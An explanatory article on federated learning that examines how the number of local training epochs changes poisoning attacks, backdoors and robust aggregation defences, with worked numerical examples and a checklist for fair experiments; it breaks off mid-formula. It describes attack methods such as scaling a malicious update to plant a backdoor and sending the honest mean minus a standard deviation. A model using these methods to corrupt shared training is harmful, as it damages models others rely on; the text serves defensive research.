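# How the number of local training epochs affects poisoning attacks and defences in federated learning

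## Federated training, poisoning attacks and robust aggregation

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Google now uses it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for the Siri voice assistant and WeBank for credit risk. The server sees neither the data nor the training, so it can do little to check a client's work, and a malicious client can send a change meant to spoil the model.

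A local epoch is one full pass by a client over its own data, and E is the number of local epochs each client completes in a round before it reports. Published results conflict on whether E should be small or large when some clients may be malicious. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, proved an upper limit on the lasting damage, and this limit shrinks as clients train for more steps, provided the steps are small enough. They report that an earlier limit from the researchers Data and Diggavi (2021) grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, found in experiments that honest clients' training settings, including E, strongly affect whether hidden (backdoor) attacks take hold. Yet almost all of the 15 papers they surveyed set E to two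 for honest clients.

### One round of federated averaging

In federated averaging, the standard algorithm, the server begins each round by sending the current global model θ to a random subset of clients. Each selected client k trains the model on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. In each local step, it draws a small batch of its examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest) and moves the model's parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The step size γ sets how far they move. After E passes over its data, the client has a model θₖ and sends the server its update, Δₖ = θₖ − θ. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and adds the result to θ to get the global model for the next round.

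In E local epochs, a client with nₖ examples and batches of size B takes K = E·nₖ/B local steps. With 600 examples and batches of 10, one epoch is 60 steps and five epochs are 300. A client with ten times the data takes ten times as many steps at the same E, so a theorem about K does not automatically apply to an experiment that varies E.

The case for several epochs is communication. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less, and phones that take part only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, for a few rounds a day. Computation on the phone is nearly free by comparison. They counted the rounds that a small image network needed to reach 99% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 100 clients, ten of them active per round, and batches of 10:

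| Local epochs per round | Rounds, digits shuffled across clients | Rounds, most clients holding only two digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 350 |
| 5 | 20 | 229 |
| 20 | 18 | 173 |

When each client computed only a single gradient per round, the same network needed 626 rounds on the shuffled data and 483 on the divided data. On shuffled data, most of the saving comes with the first epoch, which already contains 60 steps. Increasing the number of epochs from one to twenty roughly halves the rounds needed on both kinds of data, but raises the clients' total computation about tenfold.

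Averaging separately trained networks works only because they share a starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate samples. The averaged model was bad when the classifiers started from different random weights, but better than either when they started from the same weights. During long local training, each client's model moves away from the shared start towards the optimum for its own data, which is called client drift. A network that predicted the next character of text in Shakespeare's plays stopped improving or diverged when the number of local epochs, E, was very large, but the digit network showed no significant slowdown. The best E therefore depends on the task even without an attacker.

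### How malicious clients poison the model

The literature calls a client that may send anything *Byzantine*, a term from older work on unreliable computers in a network. A malicious client can attack the global model in two ways. In data poisoning, it trains as instructed but on corrupted examples, such as images with the wrong labels. In model poisoning, it manipulates the update directly, for example by flipping its sign, multiplying it, or computing it from honest clients' updates.

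A data poisoner that otherwise follows instructions runs the same number of local epochs, E, as everyone else, but a client that controls its own training can ignore E. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, lists the number of epochs and the learning rate among the settings such a client can alter. It notes that attackers often combine these changes with corrupted data, which it calls hybrid poisoning.

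Some attacks are untargeted, meaning that they aim to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. *XFED* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks that data poisoning is weak for this purpose. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared data poisoning with model poisoning under plain averaging on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset. Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, while model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered it to 73.4%.

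The same study is useful for judging how much protection a system needs. Many attack papers assume that 25% of clients are malicious, which would mean 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations. With 1% malicious clients and existing robust rules at the server, Shejwalkar and colleagues found accuracy losses below one percentage point in most settings. Shares of 10% or more are more plausible in a consortium of ten banks, where one compromised member is enough. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider this unlikely where contracts bind the members and professionals maintain the software.

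A backdoor attack makes the model give a chosen wrong answer when the input contains a trigger, but otherwise leaves its behaviour normal. The trigger can be something the attacker adds, such as a white rectangle in the corner of an image, or a natural property, such as a car being green. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that training on triggered examples alone fails, because averaging cancels most of the malicious contribution and the rest soon fades from the global model. Its attack therefore multiplies the malicious update before sending it. If the server takes a plain average over ten clients, multiplying by ten offsets the averaging, and the backdoor works after a single round.

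### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The more an untargeted attack lowers it, the more successful the attack is. On a task with ten equally common classes, 10% accuracy is no better than guessing. An effective backdoor barely changes clean accuracy, so the main measure for backdoors is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Lachnit and Karame call this backdoor accuracy.

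Attackers may lose access to training at some point, and further honest training then tends to erase the backdoor. Lachnit and Karame define backdoor lifespan as the number of rounds from the end of the attack to the last round in which the attack success rate exceeds a threshold, usually 50%. If the attack stops at round 100 and the rate is last above 50% in round 140, the lifespan is 40 rounds, regardless of how much training each round contains.

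### Robust aggregation

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no linear rule for combining updates, including plain averaging, can tolerate even one Byzantine client. An attacker who knows the other clients' updates can send one that brings the weighted sum to whatever result the attacker wants. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits this influence.

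Suppose five clients train a model with a single parameter. Four honest clients send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, whose mean is 1.0, and a malicious client sends −10. The mean of all five is −1.2, so the model moves the wrong way. The median, the middle value, is 0.9. The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.93. If the attacker had sent −1,000, the mean would have dropped to −199.2, but the median and trimmed mean would not have changed.

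An extreme value is unnecessary, though. Against both robust rules, a malicious update of 0.8 does exactly as much harm as −10, and it looks just like an honest one. The harm is small here only because the honest clients agree closely. Suppose that they send −1, 0, 2 and 3 instead. Their mean is still 1.0, but they lie ten times as far from it:

| Rule (malicious update −10) | Honest updates 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 | Honest updates −1, 0, 2, 3 |
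|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.93 | 0.33 |

The errors of the median and the trimmed mean have grown tenfold, with the same rule and the same attacker.

Real models have many parameters, often millions, and the simplest extension applies the median or trimmed mean to each parameter separately. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses both versions. Other rules treat an update as a whole:

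- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, scores each update by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps the single update with the lowest score. MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.
- Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a set threshold down to that threshold and then averages. It removes nobody, and only caps how far one client can push.
- Clustering and similarity filters compare the directions of updates. FLAME keeps the updates that point in similar directions, clips them and adds noise, while FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another too closely, on the theory that colluding attackers behave alike.

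These last two rules treat similarity in opposite ways because each filter rests on an assumption about what honest updates look like. A wrong assumption lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 1,000 clients whose data differed, Shejwalkar and colleagues report 86.6% accuracy for plain averaging, the trimmed mean and norm clipping, 84.2% for the median and 46.9% for Krum. Krum's low accuracy is unsurprising, since it discards every update except one.

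### Why the spread of honest updates sets the protection

The pattern in the five-client example has a general form. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule F robust to f malicious clients out of n if, for any updates u₁, …, uₙ and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(u₁, …, uₙ) − ū‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖uᵢ − ū‖²,

where ū is the mean of the group and the sum runs over its members. The inequality must hold for every possible group because the server does not know which clients are honest. When S is the honest group, the left side is the squared error of the rule and the right side is a coefficient κ times the variance of the honest updates. In the example, the squared error of the median is 0.4 times the honest variance in both columns of the table, and that of the trimmed mean is 0.18 times.

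The coefficient depends on the rule and on the share of malicious clients. With 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, the formulas in *Fixing by Mixing* give a κ of about 2.7 for the trimmed mean and 8 for Krum, and no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), here 0.33. The figures for the two rules are worst-case bounds and are somewhat loose. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define the smallest coefficient that works for a given rule. For the same 20 clients, they show that Krum's is between 1.3 and 7.8. They also give the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, with a coefficient of at most 4.4 in this setting if it averages 16 updates.

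Longer local training changes the other factor, the variance of honest updates, as well as the length of the average update. A change in variance changes the error an attacker can cause, so a server's level of protection can change even if its aggregation rule and assumed share of attackers stay the same.

A bounded error can still move the model in the wrong direction when the honest mean is small relative to the spread of the honest values. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious ones, −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1. The sign is wrong even though the squared error is only 1.5 times the honest variance, well within what the criterion allows for two attackers in five.

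The guarantee also does not hold in any round where the server samples more malicious clients than the rule tolerates. In one experiment by Allouah and colleagues (2024), 30 of 150 clients were malicious, and training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round.

Honest updates differ from one another because of gradient noise and heterogeneity. Gradient noise, written σ², arises because a client computes each gradient on a random batch, so the result scatters around the gradient it would get from all its data. If a phone repeats its training with newly drawn batches, its update changes because of this noise. Heterogeneity, written ζ², arises because clients hold different data, so their gradients would differ even if each client used every example it had. Averaging over more batches reduces the noise but not the heterogeneity between, for example, a phone whose user writes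 in English and one whose user writes in Portuguese.

Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, point out that malicious clients can add a small shift in every round that stays within the variance among honest clients. These shifts accumulate until training diverges, even under a robust rule. To counter the noise, they use momentum. Each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, so that a steady malicious push stands out from random variation.

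Heterogeneity across clients' data is harder to deal with. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues divided MNIST very unevenly among 17 clients, 4 of them malicious, and tried five attacks. Averaging without any attack reached 98% accuracy. Under the worst attack for each rule, Krum fell to 10%, the median to 19% and the trimmed mean to 27%. When they replaced every update with the average of its 13 nearest neighbours, itself included, before applying the same rules, the worst-case accuracies rose to 70%, 75% and 79%. This mixing step draws the updates closer together without identifying attackers, so the recovery is good evidence that the spread between updates had caused much of the lost accuracy. No method can recover all of it, because the error that attackers can force on a learning algorithm has a lower bound proportional to their share of the clients times the heterogeneity.

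## Setting up a fair comparison between different numbers of local epochs

Raising the number of local epochs changes the spread of honest updates, the number of steps each client takes, the total amount of training in the run and the amount of honest training between one malicious update and the next. Published experiments often mix these effects, so two results that both appear to be about local epochs can reflect different effects.

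### Converting epochs into steps

When Lachnit and Karame convert epochs into steps, they count only whole batches. For a client with n examples and batches of size B,

K = E · ⌊n/B⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. An even split among 100 clients gives each client 500, which make seven whole batches of 64 with 52 images left over. Two epochs are therefore 14 steps, and 20 epochs are 140.

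| Batch size | Whole batches per epoch | Steps in 2 epochs | Steps in 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3 | 6 | 60 |
| 64 | 7 | 14 | 140 |
| 32 | 15 | 30 | 300 |
| 16 | 31 | 62 | 620 |

Halving the batch size from 64 to 32 adds about as many steps as doubling the epochs (30 against 28). In this table, "two local epochs" can mean from 6 to 62 steps, so readers can't work out K from a paper that reports E but not B. Doubling the epochs also doubles the number of examples a client processes, whereas halving the batch size barely changes that number but makes each gradient noisier.

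In the example, training code that keeps the last, incomplete batch takes eight steps per epoch instead of seven. Rounding matters most for clients with little data. A client with 50 images has no whole batch of 64, so under the formula it takes no steps.

The meaning of "epoch" also needs checking in each paper. *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger, Bakshi and Bitar, 2025) uses "local epoch" for a single step on one mini-batch, so its K local epochs are K local steps in the terms used here.

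### What to hold fixed

Suppose that clients normally train for two epochs per round, which is 14 steps of size 0.1, and that training lasts 1,000 rounds. An experimenter could test 20 epochs in at least three ways. The last column of the table shows the number of steps for a client that takes part in every round.

| Setting | K | Step size γ | Rounds | γ · K | Steps over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
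| 2 epochs | 14 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 14,000 |
| 20 epochs, same rounds and step size | 140 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 14 | 140,000 |
| 20 epochs, same γ · K | 140 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 140,000 |
| 20 epochs, same total steps | 140 | 0.1 | 100 | 14 | 14,000 |

The simplest option is to keep the number of rounds and the step size fixed. This suits an operator who has a working schedule and wants to know what happens if only the number of local epochs changes. But a run with ten local epochs then contains ten times as much training as a run with one, which can improve the model whether or not anyone attacks it. *FedMID* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence at one, two, five and ten local epochs, with a default of 100 rounds. The accuracy of plain averaging under attack rose from 67.8% to 85.9% over that range. Plain averaging has no defence, so much of the gain may come from the extra training.

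The remedy is to train both with and without the attack at every value of E and report the difference. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) includes such a baseline in an experiment on MNIST with a simple linear classifier, median aggregation and 20 malicious clients out of 100. As clients did more rounds of gradient descent before reporting, the error rate fell both with and without the attack, so the results under attack alone would make all of the improvement look like robustness. At ten local rounds, the attack still raised the error rate by more than 30%.

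The second option is to hold the product of step size and number of local steps, γ · K, constant. If the gradient hardly changes, 140 steps of size 0.01 move a model about as far as 14 steps of size 0.1. The updates then stay about the same length, and the main change is that each draws on more batches. This is the natural way to test whether averaging over more batches makes honest updates agree better. It is also close to the theory of Allouah and colleagues (2024), which requires small steps. But the result does not carry over to a system whose operator raises E without changing the step size.

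Momentum complicates this design. In 13 of the 15 attack papers that Lachnit and Karame surveyed, honest clients use a momentum of 0.9, which means that each step adds 0.9 times the previous movement to the new gradient. If the gradient is constant and momentum starts from zero in each round, the steps grow towards ten times their original length. A round of 14 steps ends well before they reach that length, while most steps in a round of 140 are close to it. The 140 smaller steps therefore move the model 1.9 times as far as the 14 larger ones, even though γ · K is 1.4 in both cases. Measuring the length of the updates is safer than relying on γ · K.

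The third option keeps total local computation, K times the number of rounds, fixed. This suits an operator who has limited computation and must decide how often clients should report. Egger and colleagues used this design, keeping the product at 20,000 while going from one step per round for 20,000 rounds to ten steps per round for 2,000. The drawback is that with a larger K, the server combines the clients' work far less often. The model may get worse for that reason alone, and malicious clients also have fewer rounds in which to act.

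Any setting that changes from round to round will also differ between the runs. For example, Lachnit and Karame multiply the honest clients' learning rate by 0.999 after every round, so it falls to 90% of its starting value after 100 rounds and 37% after 1,000. Two runs with equal numbers of steps would therefore finish with very different learning rates, unless the experimenter ties the schedule to steps instead of rounds.

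No design can keep rounds, update length and total computation all fixed while K changes. Findings that appear under two of the designs are much better evidence about local training than findings that appear under just one.

### Whose training gets longer

Honest and malicious clients need not train for the same number of epochs. With E_h for the honest clients' number and E_m for the malicious clients', "varying the local epochs" can describe three experiments:

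- Changing only E_h tests a choice that the operator controls, against an attacker who does not adjust to it.
- Changing only E_m tests a choice that the attacker controls, against a fixed system.
- Changing both together tests an attacker who corrupts the data but runs the training software as instructed.

The effect of more local training depends on whether malicious clients also train for longer. If honest clients go from 14 steps to 140 and malicious clients stay at 14, the honest updates will usually grow relative to the malicious ones and have more influence on a plain average. If both groups go to 140, this advantage may disappear. Lachnit and Karame varied the step counts for honest and malicious clients separately, which makes it possible to distinguish these cases.

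E_m has little or no meaning for some attacks. *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) reports tests of a defence at different numbers of epochs only against data poisoning, because malicious updates then depend on the number of epochs much as honest ones do. Malicious updates may not depend on it in this way under model poisoning. For instance, one attack that Han and colleagues used shifts the mean of the honest updates by a multiple of their standard deviation. This attacker does not need to train for longer, but its update still changes with E_h because it is computed from honest updates.

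Increasing the number of local epochs can also strengthen an attack under one defence and weaken it under another. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) reports experiments with one to ten local epochs and finds no consistent pattern in the strength of existing attacks. As epochs increased, MPAF, an attack that uses fake clients, caused more errors under MultiKrum but fewer under the trimmed mean and norm clipping. An experiment with only one of these defences would therefore have given a clear result that did not hold for all three.

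Attack papers also use different ratios of malicious to honest training epochs. The survey by Lachnit and Karame gives both epoch counts for 14 of its 15 papers. Malicious clients trained for more epochs than honest ones in seven papers, for the same number in six and for fewer in one. In the two most unequal cases, malicious clients trained for 15 epochs and honest clients for two. With the even split above and batches of 64, that is 105 steps for a malicious client and 14 for an honest one. If one of these attacks has better published results than an attack tested with two epochs for every client, the extra training may be part of the reason.

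Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026) criticise earlier studies for using widely varying numbers of epochs, batch sizes and learning rates. Their benchmark, *BackDFL*, covers systems in which clients exchange models directly, without a server, and it lists these settings for every dataset. However, their test of one, five and ten local epochs does not specify whether malicious clients' epochs change along with the honest clients'. They also compare how long a backdoor lasts on MNIST and on FEMNIST, but the listed settings are one epoch per round for MNIST and ten for FEMNIST, so the datasets may not be the only cause of the difference.

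### Attack windows counted in rounds

Experiments on backdoors usually let the attacker act for a fixed number of rounds, called the attack window. In Lachnit and Karame's main experiments, the window lasts 200 rounds. The server selects ten clients per round, and a tenth of all clients are malicious, so on average one selected client per round is malicious.

With the even split above and batches of 64, honest clients take 9 × 14 × 200 = 25,200 steps during the window when they train for two epochs, and 252,000 when they train for 20. The malicious clients send about 200 updates in both cases, so there is ten times as much honest training per malicious update at 20 epochs. A weaker backdoor at 20 epochs could come from this extra training, from some property of long local training itself, or from both.

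Shortening the window to 20 rounds would equalise the honest steps, but the malicious clients would then send about 20 updates instead of 200. That would hamper an attacker who relies on accumulating many small shifts, and matter much less to one who multiplies a single update enough to replace the global model. Running both windows is more informative. If the backdoor is weaker at 20 epochs even when the attacker keeps all 200 rounds and honest clients take no more steps in total, the amount of honest computation cannot explain the difference. With K fixed, the experimenter can limit the honest steps by selecting fewer honest clients per round, though that also raises the malicious share, which makes the test harsher.

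Backdoor lifespan has the same problem, because it is also measured in rounds. Suppose that a backdoor disappears after a certain number of honest steps, however these are divided into rounds. At 14 steps per round, a lifespan of 40 rounds is 560 steps for each participating honest client. At 140 steps per round, the same 560 steps take four rounds. The lifespan falls by 90%, although the backdoor survives the same amount of training. Lachnit and Karame report reductions of over 91% between two and 20 epochs, only slightly more than this calculation predicts. The reported reduction is therefore weak evidence that long local training makes a backdoor more fragile per step, but it is still useful to an operator whose rounds run on a fixed timetable, because the backdoor disappears sooner.

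When the attack window starts also matters. Lachnit and Karame begin the attack at round 1,000, when their model is close to convergence. A model trained with a different E may be at a different stage of training by then, so an alternative is to start the attack at the same clean accuracy for every E.

Other settings may also change when the attack begins. In the original experiments with A3FL, a backdoor attack that adapts its trigger to the expected movement of the global model, the honest learning rate dropped to 0.002 at the start of the window. Lachnit and Karame changed only this schedule, using a constant rate of 0.02 instead. The attack success rate after the window fell by about 42%, the backdoor's lifespan by up to 79%, and clean accuracy by up to 9.7%. Comparing epoch counts under the original schedule would test honest clients while their steps were unusually small.

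### A checklist for reading or designing a comparison

- Who trains longer: give E_h and E_m separately. If the attacker does not train, explain how it produces its update.
- Step size: give the starting value, the momentum and the schedule, including whether the rate falls per round or per step.
- Batch size: give B for both groups of clients, the resulting K and the treatment of incomplete batches.
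- Rounds: give the number of rounds and the clean accuracy without an attack at every value of E.
- Data split: use the same split for every E and report the smallest and largest client. Many studies draw the split from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter makes clients more alike as it rises. Han and colleagues and Bouchiha and colleagues set it to 0.5 by default, and Lachnit and Karame to 0.9, so their results at the same E also differ in heterogeneity.
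- Attack window: give its first and last rounds, the number of malicious updates and the number of honest steps. Report lifespan in steps as well as rounds.
- Defence thresholds: say whether they stay fixed or change with E. A clipping threshold chosen at two epochs may cut most honest updates at 20. Some defences also do training of their own. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset to obtain a reference update, and Han and colleagues set its number of epochs equal to the clients'.
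- Seeds: repeat each setting with different random seeds and report the spread between runs. The experiments in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* are averages of 50 trials. Han and colleagues give an attack success rate of 50.9% ± 25.1 for plain averaging on CIFAR-10, but their ± is the variation over the last ten epochs of training, which can be much smaller or larger than the variation between runs.

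## How honest and malicious updates change as local training lengthens

With a fixed step size, longer local training makes honest updates larger and more spread out. The average update grows faster than the spread, so honest updates differ less relative to their size. Both effects appear in a model with a single parameter, where they can be calculated exactly.

### The spread of honest updates

Suppose that the global model is one number, x, and that honest client i has the loss

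(a/2)(x − cᵢ)².

The client's optimum is cᵢ, and the curvature a sets how steeply the loss rises on either side of it. The gradient is a(x − cᵢ), but in each local step the client sees this value plus gradient noise with variance σ². One step of size γ multiplies the client's distance from its optimum by 1 − γa and adds some noise. After K steps, and leaving the noise aside, the client has covered the fraction

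s = 1 − (1 − γa)^K

of the distance to its optimum. If the average honest optimum lies at a distance d from the global model, the mean honest update is s·d.

Honest updates differ partly because the clients move towards different optima. This contributes s² times the variance of the optima, Var(c). The rest comes from noise. Later steps pull the client back towards its optimum, so the noise from any one step shrinks by the factor 1 − γa in every step that follows. Adding up the contributions gives

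variance = s² · Var(c) + γ²σ² · Σ (1 − γa)^(2j),

where the sum runs from j = 0 to K − 1. With γ = 0.1 and a, σ², Var(c) and d all equal to 1, the results are:

| Local steps K | Mean update | Variance from different optima | Variance from noise | Total variance | Total variance ÷ squared mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
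| 20 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 1.07 |

Between one step and 20, the variance (absolute spread) grows 41-fold, but the squared mean grows 77-fold, so the relative spread in the last column falls by almost half.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for a real network. The model leaves out momentum and gives every client the same curvature and number of steps. It also draws fresh noise at every step, whereas a real client reuses the same examples in each epoch, so the errors in its steps are not independent.

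The assumption of equal steps matters when clients hold different amounts of data. If one client takes 5 steps and another takes 20, their updates are 0.41 and 0.88 even if they have the same optimum and no noise. A robust rule would treat this difference as disagreement.

Relative spread falls only because the contribution of noise falls, from 1.00 to 0.20 and then 0.07. The different optima contribute Var(c)/d², which is 1 here for every K. If the clients held identical data, only the noise would remain and the relative spread would fall by a factor of 15. If the variance of the optima were 10 instead of 1, the relative spread would only fall from 11 to 10.07. Longer training therefore helps honest clients agree if they differ mostly because of noise, but does little if they differ mostly because of their data.

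With a fixed step size, longer local training reduces the relative contribution of noise only up to a point. In this example it never falls below 0.053, because a client that has reached its optimum keeps moving around it, and only its most recent steps affect where it stops.

Relative spread also grows as the global model approaches the average optimum, because the mean update shrinks while the variance stays the same. At a distance of 0.1 from the optimum instead of 1, the relative spread is 200 for one step, 120 for five and 107 for 20. Near the end of training, honest updates mostly cancel one another, so an attacker needs only a small malicious update to outweigh what is left.

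### Fixed thresholds and scale-free rules

The effect of norm clipping with a fixed threshold depends on the absolute size of updates. Suppose that the threshold is 0.5 and that honest updates follow a normal distribution with the means and variances in the table. Clipping would shorten 0.2% of honest updates at one local step, 44% at five and 73% at 20. A malicious update of length 0.5, the longest that clipping allows, is five times as long as the mean honest update at one step but only 0.57 times as long at 20. A threshold that barely limits an attacker during short training can therefore slow honest clients during long training.

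The median, the trimmed mean and Krum have no such threshold. Doubling every update doubles their output, so only the spread of the updates relative to their mean matters. Under the robustness criterion of Allouah and colleagues, the error can't reverse the direction of the honest mean if κ times the honest variance is smaller than the squared mean. At a distance of 1, κ must therefore be below 0.50, 0.83 and 0.94 for 1, 5 and 20 steps. For any rule, κ is at least f/(n − 2f), where f of the n clients are malicious, so the criterion can guarantee the right direction only if malicious clients make up less than 25%, 31% and 33% of the total. The gain from more steps is modest, and at a distance of 0.1 all three limits are below 1%.

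The two kinds of spread need not move in opposite directions. If the operator reduces the step size in proportion to 1/K, both fall:

| Local steps K | Step size γ | Mean update | Variance | Variance ÷ squared mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.0200 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.096 | 0.0111 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.0096 | 1.05 |

The relative spread is almost the same as with a fixed step size, but the variance now halves instead of growing 41-fold. The drawback is that 20 steps now move the model no further than one step did before. Allouah and colleagues rely on this kind of scaling in their proof about training under attack, which the next section explains.

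A client can get the same reduction in noise without updating its model between gradients. Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, contrast local training with mini-batch training, in which each client computes all K gradients at the model it received and averages them. In the one-parameter model, this gives a relative spread of 1 + 1/K, or 2.00, 1.20 and 1.05, which matches the table above. Sequential steps can add progress per round. Patel and colleagues note that part of the error of mini-batch training depends only on the number of rounds, so computing more gradients per client does not reduce it.

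### A malicious client in the same model

Suppose the global model is at 0, the average honest optimum is at 1, and a malicious client trains towards −1, for instance because it has mislabelled its data. Its loss curvature and step size match those of the honest clients, and we leave out its noise for simplicity. Its update then differs from the honest mean by the sum of the two fractions s, one for its own number of steps and one for the honest clients'.

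| Honest steps | Malicious steps | Gap in honest standard deviations | Honest updates at least as far out on that side | Honest progress left after averaging 9 honest clients with 1 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 8% | 80% |
| 5 | 5 | 1.8 | 3% | 80% |
| 20 | 20 | 1.9 | 3% | 80% |
| 1 | 20 | 6.9 | almost none | 2% |
| 20 | 1 | 1.1 | 14% | 89% |

The fourth column shows roughly how many honest clients a filter would have to discard to catch the malicious one, again assuming that honest updates are normally distributed.

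When honest and malicious clients both train for longer, the malicious client becomes slightly easier to distinguish because the noise shrinks relative to the updates. The gap stays below two standard deviations, however long they train. An honest client whose own optimum was at −1 would send the same update apart from noise, so the update alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

Unequal training has a much larger effect. A malicious client that takes 20 steps while honest clients take one cancels almost all of their progress under plain averaging, but a filter should easily detect its update at 6.9 standard deviations. If only the honest clients train for longer, the malicious update does less harm but is also harder to detect, because it lies well within the range of honest updates. A defence may therefore detect fewer malicious clients at a higher E_h even though the model is safer,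 so comparing detection rates across epoch counts is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy and attack success.

None of this applies to an attacker that computes its update instead of training. If it knows the honest mean and standard deviation and sends the mean minus one standard deviation, its gap is 1.0 for every K, and longer training does not expose it. In absolute terms the gap grows from 0.14 at one step to 0.91 at 20, because the attacker scales its push to the honest spread. With nine honest clients and plain averaging, the attack removes 14% of the honest progress at one step, 11% at five and 10% at 20, falling in proportion to the honest spread relative to the mean.

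Allouah and colleagues test an attack of this kind, called A Little Is Enough. They also test an attack called mimic, in which malicious clients copy an honest client so that their updates are not outliers.

### Drift changes where training settles

In the examples so far, every client has the same curvature, and averaging settles at the average of the clients' optima for any K. If curvatures differ, longer local training moves this point, and the model becomes less accurate even without an attacker.

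Take two honest clients with curvatures 1 and 4 and optima 0 and 1, a step size of 0.1 and no noise. Their average loss is lowest at x = 0.8. This is closer to the optimum of the client with curvature 4, whose loss rises more steeply. Averaging stops moving the model when the two updates cancel, at

x = s₂ / (s₁ + s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the fractions of the distance that the clients with curvature 1 and 4 cover in a round.

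| Local steps K | s₁ | s₂ | Stationary point | Average loss there | Remaining distance closed per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.214 | 67% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.290 | 94% |

With one step, the clients influence the average in the correct ratio of 1 to 4. With 20 steps, both come close to their own optima, so the steepness of their losses barely affects the average, which ends up near the midpoint, 0.5. No filter can remove this error, because neither client is malicious and discarding either one would leave the model at 0 or 1.

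The last column shows why the error is easy to miss in a short experiment. If the model starts at 0, the run with 20 local steps is closest to the true optimum after one round. The one-step run overtakes the 20-step run in the fourth round and the five-step run in the seventh.

Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, proves that this trade-off holds for quadratic losses in general. A lower ratio between the largest and smallest fractions s allows faster convergence, and in the example this ratio falls from 4 to 2.25 and then 1.14. For each ratio, Wang derives the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve if all clients apply the same rescaling to their gradients, and shows that ordinary local gradient descent achieves it when the steps are small enough. With curvatures between 1 and 4 and gradients as different as in this example, the worst-case error is 0.12 at five steps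 and 0.27 at 20, close to the example's actual errors of 0.11 and 0.27.

More rounds do not bring the model to the true optimum either. The 2025 thesis *What Makes Local Updates Effective* proves that, for quadratic losses, the model converges to a fixed point as the number of rounds grows. It also bounds the distance between that point and the true optimum in terms of the step size, K and the curvatures.

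*The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) shows that many large steps lead to the average of the clients' optima, but reducing the step size as K grows can recover the correct point. In the example, a step size of 0.1/K gives a stationary point of 0.78 for both five and 20 steps. The remaining error of about 0.02 does not disappear as K rises further, because that would require the step size to fall faster than 1/K.

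Another remedy is to correct the local steps. SCAFFOLD, a variant of federated averaging, estimates how each client's direction differs from the global one and subtracts the difference during local training, which preserves the correct optimum. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) found that SCAFFOLD doubles the communication per round. Its accuracy was also poor when the server sampled ten of 100 clients per round, probably because each client updated its correction too rarely.

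The quadratic example above also leaves out a source of error that could make long local training worse in a neural network. *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024) confirms that with quadratic losses, all of the bias comes from differences between clients, and there is none after a single local step. With other losses, gradient noise alone can bias the result, even if all clients have the same data.

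### A general bound on drift

For losses that need not be quadratic, theorists usually measure drift by V, the average squared distance between the clients' models and their mean during a round. Gorbunov, Hanzely and Richtárik (2020), in *Local SGD*, use a bound from earlier work:

expected V ≤ 3Kγ²σ² + 6K²γ²ζ².

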